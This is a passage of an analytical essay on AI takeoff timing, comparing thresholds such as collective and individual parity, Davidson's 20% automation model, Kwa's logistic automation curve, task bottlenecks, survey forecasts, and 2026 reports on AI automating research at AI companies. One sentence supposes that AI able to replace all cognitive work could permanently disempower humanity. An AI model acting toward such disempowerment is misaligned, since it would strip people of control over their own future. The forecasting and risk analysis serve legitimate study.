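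$$qN^k \ge M^k, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad N \ge M q^{-1/k}$$

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and an AI system is one fifth as productive as each of them. If $k$ is 0.5, matching the staff takes 25,000 copies of the system, because the copies have to make up for a fivefold difference in productivity, and increasing output fivefold takes 25 times as many workers. The table gives the number of copies for other values.

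| Quality of one copy | k = 1 | k = 0.75 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 8,550 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,520 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 397 | 250 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for the corresponding number in their model of technological progress, so multiplying research effort by 100 speeds up research about 30-fold. They call this conservative. They note that Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers occurs because the most able people go into research first and later recruits are weaker. Later copies of an AI system are as able as the first, which would put $k$ closer to 1. But identical copies may be more likely than different people to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower $k$.

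Scarce computing power delays collective parity. If the laboratory obtains an AI system exactly as good as its researchers but can run only 50 copies, the system has reached individual parity, but collective parity requires 20 times as many copies. Reaching that total takes 11 months if the number of copies grows 25-fold a year and 22 months if it grows fivefold.

Abundant computing power has the opposite effect. If a laboratory can afford to run 25,000 copies of the weaker system, the copies together match its staff, even though no single copy could do a researcher's job. If the system needs another two years to become as good as one researcher, collective parity comes two years before individual parity.

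The same reasoning shows how much the size of the group matters. If copies of a given quality multiply by a factor $g$ each year, the lag between matching a group of $M_1$ people and matching a larger group of $M_2$ is

$$\frac{\ln(M_2/M_1)}{\ln g}$$

years. Both $q$ and $k$ cancel out. In the next table, the sizes of the laboratory and the field are invented, while the other two are MacAskill and Moorhouse's round figures.

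| Group | People | Lag after the laboratory, 25-fold growth | Lag after the laboratory, fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1,000 | none | none |
| Field | 100,000 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| All working researchers | 10 million | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 4.9 years | 9.9 years |

So changing the baseline from one laboratory to all the world's researchers shortens the takeoff interval by roughly three to six years, if superintelligence arrives on the same date. That is longer than the 1.5-year takeoff that the AI Futures Project forecasts. Anyone who expects such a short takeoff must think that the quality of AI will improve very quickly, since copying alone wouldn't raise AI from one laboratory's research capacity to the world's in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to put some of their gains into smarter models instead of more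 copies. The last row probably exaggerates the lag, because it counts everyone alive as a researcher.

A serious flaw in the formula is that, for any quality above zero, it gives a number of copies that will be enough, even for tasks where no number would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won. Voting may not be the best way to combine so many opinions, but it would be surprising if a million beginners could have beaten him by any method.

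Many weak attempts can add up to a success. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a mathematical proof, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and a proof-checking program can pick out the correct one. But a million copies are no better than one if each copy's chance is zero, and finding a good answer doesn't help much if nobody can tell it from a bad one.

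Some of AI's recent successes may be of the favourable kind. In the comments on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one reader suggests that AI does well on very large programming projects partly because they are easy to divide and delegate. The reader expects AI to do worse on work that would be hard to give to a giant team whose members each know little about the whole.

Human review can also limit how much work gets done. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. It also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a person must read every code change, the number of reviewers limits output, however many copies of the model are writing code.

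### The objection from the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Magnus Vinding have both objected that comparing AI with individuals locates human ability in the wrong place. No individual can build a computer, because that takes mines, chip factories, power stations, thousands of specialised firms and knowledge accumulated over centuries. The ability to improve AI therefore resides in the whole economy. A machine that matched one person would have only a tiny part of that ability, and a laboratory full of such machines would have a larger but still small part. On this view, the relevant starting threshold is near the civilization baseline, and AI's approach to it may look like ordinary economic growth in which machines do more and more of the work.

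The usual reply is that automating AI research is a much smaller task than automating the economy. A laboratory can improve its software without taking over the mines and factories, because the rest of the economy keeps supplying chips and electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "software feedback loop", in which AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, without any increase in physical inputs. They think such a loop is about as likely as not to make progress accelerate.

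Making researchers more productive isn't enough to start an AI takeoff. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, rapid and sustained progress requires each doubling of research effort to at least double software performance, through many successive doublings. They cite estimates that it generally has done so in several areas of software.

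Cotra's scheme accommodates both sides of this disagreement. She applies adequacy, parity and supremacy separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them and the power plants that run them. She forecasts that the production stages will come after supremacy in research. In her terms, Hanson and Vinding's argument supports starting the clock at parity in production, which is later than most of the starting points that AI companies discuss.

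The reply has a weakness, however, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labour $L$ and experimental computing power $C$ are equally important, and that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

$$\sqrt{L \times C}$$

Ten times as much labour with the same computing power then makes progress only about 3.2 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require a hundred times as much labour, or more chips, which the wider economy has to make. The objection therefore seems weak as an account of when AI research starts to speed up, but stronger as a reason to expect a limit on the speed-up while the rest of the economy stays the same.

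### AI research at the laboratories in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

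IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels, so Anthropic was using its own AI to judge its own AI. The index also measures AI's share of the work, not its contribution to progress. If the 26% is mostly routine engineering, people may still be making nearly all the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

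About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By the copies formula with $k$ at 0.5, that many agents would match a hypothetical staff of 1,000 if each were 18% as productive as a person. But people were involved in every part of the measured work. If one agent can't choose a research direction, 30,000 copies of it can't either, and the formula doesn't account for this.

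In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI made the more modest-sounding claim that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. The intern standard describes what one individual can do, so meeting it doesn't show how much research all the automated interns running at OpenAI contribute together.

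None of these measures shows whether AI makes research faster. METR looked for that effect at Anthropic between August and October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using staff interviews and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test results, the pace had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

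METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help other developers go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast by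 comparison.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. This gives a numerical threshold for collective progress, but the date it was met, if it has been, is uncertain. In August Anthropic said that its models hadn't reached it. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company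 had published an assessment in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't. A takeoff clock based on this threshold could therefore have started in July or November, or may not have started yet, depending on whether expected progress counts.

METR's figures also give a rough test of whether one laboratory, rather than the world, has reached MacAskill and Moorhouse's parity. With their exponent of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put Anthropic almost exactly at parity.

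Cotra's calculation makes AI's contribution much larger. AI improves through more computing power as well as better algorithms. If each supplied half of the original progress and only the algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. If algorithms supplied two thirds, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes, as in the square-root formula above, that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she arrives at perhaps tenfold, though she says much more or much less is plausible.

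Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, up to twelvefold, in informal polls. Infobae reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

Cotra uses "tenfold" to mean that research moves as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. In the copies formula, making everyone ten times as fast multiplies output by ten. Matching that output by adding people would take more than 21 times as many if $k$ is 0.75, and a hundred times as many if $k$ is 0.5. If she is right, AI has added far more to Anthropic's research than doubling its research staff would.

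Even so, AI research at Anthropic is probably still short of Cotra's parity. Removing the AI would slow progress by nearly 40% on METR's central figures, or by more if the remaining ideas have become harder to find. Removing the people would presumably slow it more, because by McCandlish's account METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It is harder to tell whether the research has reached adequacy, since nobody has tried running the laboratory without people.

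Cotra gave her dates for the three stages before METR published its findings. She now considers those findings the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She does not present this as a forecast. If it proved correct, AI research would have to pass through parity and supremacy in less than a year, and the three years she had put between adequacy and supremacy would shrink to months, unless AI research reached adequacy well before now.

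## Parity on most tasks or on all tasks

An AI company whose systems do most of its research still needs people for the rest, and definitions of human-level AI differ on whether "most" is enough. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia's definition requires AI to match people across "virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Impacts surveys of researchers use a stricter standard, requiring machines that can do every task, including physical ones. AI could meet OpenAI's definition years before it meets the surveys' standard, so a takeoff clock based on OpenAI's definition would start that much earlier.

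Cotra took up the first two wordings in early 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, after the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She disagreed because people could still do a number of useful things that the model couldn't, such as managing a profitable vending machine. One such failure is enough to refute a claim of parity on all tasks, but not a claim of parity on most tasks, which depends on how many tasks the model can do as well as people. Cotra also complains that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all" very differently.

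### What the percentage counts

A figure for task coverage is meaningful only once the list of tasks and their weights are fixed. Suppose a small building firm has five tasks, and AI does three of them as well as the staff.

| Task | Hours a week | Wage per hour | AI at parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine messages | 30 | $20 | yes |
| Writing reports | 20 | $30 | yes |
| Scheduling | 10 | $20 | yes |
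| Engineering design | 40 | $100 | no |
| Installation on site | 100 | $25 | no |

AI covers 60% of the firm's tasks by number, 30% by hours and 18% by wages. Counting only cognitive tasks, which excludes installation, raises these figures to 75%, 60% and 26%. The AI has therefore reached parity on "most" of the work by three of these six measures. The share by number is the easiest to distort, because it depends on how finely someone divides the work. Splitting engineering design into structural, electrical and drainage design would lower the first figure from 60% to 43% without any change in what the AI can do.

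Figures for real companies vary as much. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of their AI research entirely to AI. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merges, and Anthropic's automation index, on which AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work. Claude led only 26% of the work on that index. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour, so agents accounted for 85% of all workdays. None of these figures measures the share of research tasks on which AI has reached parity with a researcher.

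A list of tasks can cover a wide range of occupations and still be incomplete. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks derived from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect models to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at minimally sufficient quality.

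A 70% success rate could mean 70% coverage, with AI succeeding every time at 70% of the tasks, or it could mean that AI fails 30% of the time at every task and might not match a competent worker at any of them. The list also includes only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so it leaves out many of the tasks that AI will probably reach last. However, Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. AI is therefore less likely to jump from 50% coverage to 90%, and the two thresholds are more likely to have clearly different dates.

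The task list also needs a date. Suppose AI takes over half of the work on a list drawn up in 2020, and the people it frees move into new jobs that AI can't do. If those jobs add half as much work as was on the original list, AI covers 50% of the old list but only 33% of an updated one. Weighting tasks by current prices has a similar effect, since tasks that AI makes very cheap shrink as a share of spending. AI could keep taking over tasks for decades and never reach a high percentage of a list that changes like this.

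Cotra's preferred milestone in Planned Obsolescence is a self-sufficient AI population rather than a percentage of tasks. This means AI systems and machinery that could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. They would have to run power stations, mine quartz for chips and build robots, but wouldn't have to wait tables. Only tasks needed for self-sufficiency count, and AI must be able to do all of them. She thinks this might happen within five years and more likely than not will within ten. As a starting threshold, it would come very late because it requires physical work and actual deployment as well as ability.

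### Starting the clock at 20% of cognitive tasks

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made the most detailed case for starting the clock early. He starts it when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops it when AI could readily automate all of them. He calls this endpoint AGI, which is roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins.

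A cognitive task, in his sense, is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's work includes some, such as working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next, but the physical labour doesn't count. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they have. Automating a task also requires enough copies of the AI to replace the people who do it.

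Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% would be too low, because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it paid for human labour. A fifth of that half is $10 trillion a year, which he estimates AI at the 20% level could add.

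He starts the clock so early because he thinks disagreements about takeoff speed are mainly about how long AI will take to reach human level after it has become hugely influential. He believes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. Starting the clock only then would leave out the years when people could still learn from weaker systems and prepare.

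Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by taking the gap between the *effective compute* needed for AI at the 20% level and for AGI, and dividing it by how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so better algorithms, better chips and more spending all increase it. His best guess was that the gap is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), though anything from one to eight seemed plausible.

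He acknowledges that the evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only one or two. But that comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, whereas AI may be far better at some tasks than at others and could automate many tasks while still being quite limited. He also considered how hard it is to automate part of a job. If employers have to reorganise a whole job before AI can do a fifth of it, AI at the 20% level may need to be nearly as good as AI that can do everything, which would make the gap small.

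To estimate the speed, he started with a simple calculation in which human investment alone increases effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Adding further bottlenecks raised the estimate to 12 years, and allowing AI to speed up research and economic growth lowered it to five.

A toy model in the report shows why automation makes such a difference. Let $x$ be the distance left to AGI, which starts at 1 and ends at 0. At a constant speed of 1, crossing the final fraction $f$ of the distance takes a time of $f$. If the speed is instead $1/x$, progress gets faster as AGI approaches, and the time is

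$$\int_0^f x\,dx = \frac{f^2}{2}$$

The ratio of the two times is $2/f$. Going from 20% to 100% covers the last 0.8 of the distance, so $f = 0.8$ and automation makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast. The full simulations gave roughly the same speedup.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In the main set, the median computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms was about $10^{36}$ elementary operations. He ran another set with a median of about $10^{31}$ because some people thought his requirement was too high. The table gives the years from 20% to 100%, and its last two columns give his personal estimates after allowing for what the model leaves out.

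| Percentile | Whole economy, $10^{36}$ | AI research, $10^{36}$ | Whole economy, $10^{31}$ | AI research, $10^{31}$ | Whole economy, personal | AI research, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 20 | 25 |

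"AI research" here includes both software and hardware development. Its interval is longer because he thinks AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If so, AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, and by the time it reaches 20% of all cognitive tasks, it has already automated much of the research and is improving quickly. In simulations of the same events, the choice between the two lists changes the median by 1.4 years in the main set and by two years in the other.

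The simulations stop at AGI. Davidson estimated separately that getting from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it down. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Human effort was already doubling software efficiency about once a year, and AGI would increase the labour available for that work more than tenfold, so he thought the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less. He said he could be wrong because the remaining improvements might be much harder to find, and researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments or repeat training runs that last for months.

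Under these estimates, starting the clock earlier can make the measured takeoff much longer. If superintelligence follows AGI by six months, an invented figure that fits his estimate, takeoff lasts half a year when measured from AGI. His median lag between 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI is 2.9 years, so takeoff measured from the 20% mark lasts 3.4 years, almost seven times as long.

### How events overtook the 2023 inputs

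Several of Davidson's inputs now look too slow. He assumed that the algorithms for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years, which he called conservative. In METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together these increase effective compute 13-fold a year, or by 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 3.6 years to cross instead of eight, even if AI doesn't accelerate progress any further.

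AI's starting position has also changed. Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023, and he discarded simulations in which it could already automate more than 5% of AI research. Kwa put the automated share of AI research at 25% to 50% in January 2026, and wrote that it had been minimal before 2025. If he is right, and the share for hardware research isn't much lower, Davidson's clock for AI research started during 2025. It is much harder to say whether his clock for the whole economy has started, because nobody has measured what share of the world's cognitive tasks AI could readily automate.

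Davidson's main simulations gave an even chance of full automation by 2043, and the simulations with the lower training requirement moved that date to late 2033. Updating the model for the faster growth since then moves its median date for AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. So the lower requirement, with its median takeoff of 1.7 years, may now be the better guide. But a faster approach to AGI doesn't by itself show that the gap between 20% and 100% automation is small, and Kwa calls his numbers educated guesses.

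### The last few percent of AI research

Kwa wanted a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, which produced the 1.5-year takeoff forecast discussed earlier. His model has eight parameters instead of 33. He presents it as a forecast of when AI will automate AI research and doesn't try to model what happens afterwards. It is useful for comparing starting thresholds because most of the lag between them falls within the period it covers.

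Write $f$ for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, $E$ for effective compute and $E_{50}$ for the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. Kwa's assumption amounts to

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{50}}\right)^{v}$$

where $v$ measures how readily improvements in AI turn into automation. The resulting curve is logistic: it rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again, and approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Kwa chose it because it is the simplest curve of this kind. It also fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half of the work, each further improvement automates a constant fraction of what remains.

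If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, getting from a share $f_1$ to a share $f_2$ takes

$$\frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{\ln\dfrac{f_2}{1-f_2}-\ln\dfrac{f_1}{1-f_1}}{\ln g}$$

years. Take $1/v = 2.5$, which is within Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2, and 13-fold growth. At 50% automation the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks is 1, and at 90% it is 9. Effective compute must therefore grow by a factor of $9^{2.5}$, or 243, which takes about 2.1 years. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for the ends of the range.

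| $1/v$ | 50% to 90% | 90% to 99% | 50% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.5 | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 4.2 | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |

With the middle value, going from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%, although it adds less than one percentage point. Moving the starting threshold from 90% to 99% shortens the takeoff interval by 2.3 years if superintelligence arrives on the same date, and with a threshold of 100% the clock would never start.

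That last result comes from the shape of the curve, which Kwa chose as a conservative assumption. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% instead, so AI automates all coding at some finite level of ability. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. With the same slope and growth as in the middle row, a curve takes three years to go from 50% to 100% if its ceiling is 105%, and 4.5 years if its ceiling is 101%. Nobody can measure the ceiling directly, but it determines when, or whether, AI passes a threshold that requires every task.

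The figures in the table also hold the pace of progress constant. Automation would shorten them, because people could spend all their time on the tasks that aren't automated. Going from 50% to 90% automation leaves people a fifth as much to do, so each remaining task gets five times as much human labour. Kwa raises labour to a power $\alpha$ to allow for diminishing returns, and his ranges imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.2, five times the labour makes research about 1.4 times as fast. By 99% automation, research is 2.2 times as fast as at 50%, if computing power and the difficulty of improving the software stay the same.

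Kwa expects software to get harder to improve and the growth of computing power to slow after 2029. At a constant pace and with $1/v$ at 2.5, his starting share of 25% to 50% in January 2026 would reach 99% between mid-2030 and mid-2031. The median in his simulations is 2032, so the forces that slow progress seem to outweigh the help from automation, though his range for $1/v$ is also centred a little above 2.5. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, and he thinks testing the model against earlier data probably isn't feasible because there was so little automation before 2025.

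### How much the remaining tasks slow everything down

AI still can't do every task in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading AI companies now delegate all of their coding to AI, yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But the paper argues that full automation of AI research within a few years should be taken seriously, because the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

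The bottleneck argument explains why a few such tasks could matter so much. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI learns to do 90 of them almost instantly. People still have to do the other ten hours, so the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI is at its own part. In general, if AI automates a share $f$ of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, the speed-up is at most

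$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up, also limits how much automation can speed up research. Automating 50% of the work makes research at most twice as fast, automating 90% at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% at most a hundred times as fast. So when AI reaches parity on "most" tasks, nearly all of the possible acceleration may still lie ahead. Someone who wants the takeoff clock to start when research speeds up dramatically has a reason to require parity on much more than half of tasks.

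One reply is that people can reorganise the remaining tasks, do them less often or drop them. Suppose a team has a planning meeting that takes five hours out of every 100, which is hardly worth the trouble of abolishing. If AI makes the other 95 hours of work ten times as fast, though, the meeting takes up about a third of the total, and the team has a strong reason to shorten it or hold it once for every ten projects. Similarly, a company whose staff can't keep up with reviewing code might have people check only the riskiest changes.

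Economists express this as substitution, meaning how far more work on one task can make up for less work on another. Davidson uses a formula in which the maximum effect of automating a share $f$ of tasks is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that gets closer to zero as substitution gets easier. His best guess of $-0.5$ makes the exponent 3. By Kwa's account, the AI Futures Model uses about $-2$ for coding tasks, which makes it 1.5. Kwa assumes no substitution at all, which gives an exponent of 1 and Amdahl's law.

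| Share automated | No substitution (Kwa) | $\rho = -2$ (AI Futures Model) | $\rho = -0.5$ (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These limits assume unlimited AI labour, and no laboratory will get close to the larger ones. But they show that the tenfold cap at 90% depends on an assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson calls his own evidence on the strength of these bottlenecks only weakly relevant.

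The reply is weaker for some tasks than for others. A company can cancel a meeting, but it can't learn the result of a three-month training run without waiting for it to finish. Reorganising work also takes time, and a takeoff of a year or two might not leave enough. Physical bottlenecks would also remain after the human one was removed. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs with no additional machines or equipment would increase the world's output about sixfold.

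The need for computing power also limits the gain from faster labour. Multiplying labour by ten makes research about 3.2 times as fast under the square-root formula used earlier, but only about 1.6 times as fast in Kwa's model if $\alpha$ is 0.2.

An estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers' work also implies a share of tasks automated. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's research labour had become perhaps ten times as productive by autumn 2026. If tasks can't substitute for each other, that would require AI to have automated at least 90% of the work. With Davidson's exponent, it could be as little as 54%. The same speed-up is therefore compatible with having only just passed "most" tasks and with having nearly reached "all". At the constant pace calculated above, even a laboratory that was at 50% in January 2026 wouldn't reach 90% until early 2028. So either automation is well ahead of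 that pace, or tasks substitute for each other better than Kwa assumes, or Cotra's estimate is too high.

### All tasks and all occupations

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave much later dates for one of two thresholds that both seem to mean "everything". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

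A difference of 69 years is very hard to justify. An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* interprets the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted on a jury.

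Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They write that it would be a framing effect insofar as the two questions describe the same event, meaning that the wording changed the answers. Before forecasting the automation of all occupations, respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of especially difficult cases, while "every task" is abstract enough that people may picture only typical ones. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, which might also have led to earlier forecasts.

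Answers to the question about tasks also depended on how it was framed. Half of the respondents were given certain years and estimated the chance of reaching the milestone by each. The other half were given certain probabilities and estimated the year by which the milestone would be that likely. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away.

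The dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a continuous probability distribution to each person's few answers and then aggregate the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. These choices matter particularly for the 2116 date, which is 93 years ahead. Respondents who were given years usually estimated the chances for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their probabilities at 93 years come from extending a fitted curve.

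The survey's questions about particular tasks allow a better comparison between "most" and "all". Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks, from folding laundry to coding a payment website, would be feasible for AI. They gave 33 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but put the even chance for all human tasks 24 years away. That suggests a lag of at least 14 years between most tasks on this list and all human tasks, though the list isn't a representative sample of human work and the two kinds of question were worded differently.

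AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task by 2042 and a 50% chance that they will do every occupation by 2098.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
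| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is smaller than in any earlier edition but still more than half a century. The survey took place in December 2024, so the answers are older than the publication date suggests. Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%, with 1,580 respondents remaining in the analysis. It also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from.

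If the clock started at the date forecast for every occupation, it could start after the takeoff had ended. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming workers in every occupation by 2116. They also gave a median 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of being able to do every task. If machines can do every task in 2047, such AI is therefore more likely than not by 2077, 39 years before the clock would start. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the 2077 date assumes that AI can do every task by 2047.

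## Capability at any price or at the price of a human

The surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply" than people. Without the cost condition, AI could meet the definition much sooner. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought AI could plausibly match humans at any cost years before it matched them at human cost, and that the earlier milestone should arguably be much less exciting economically. She wrote that people often imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they have never distinguished them.

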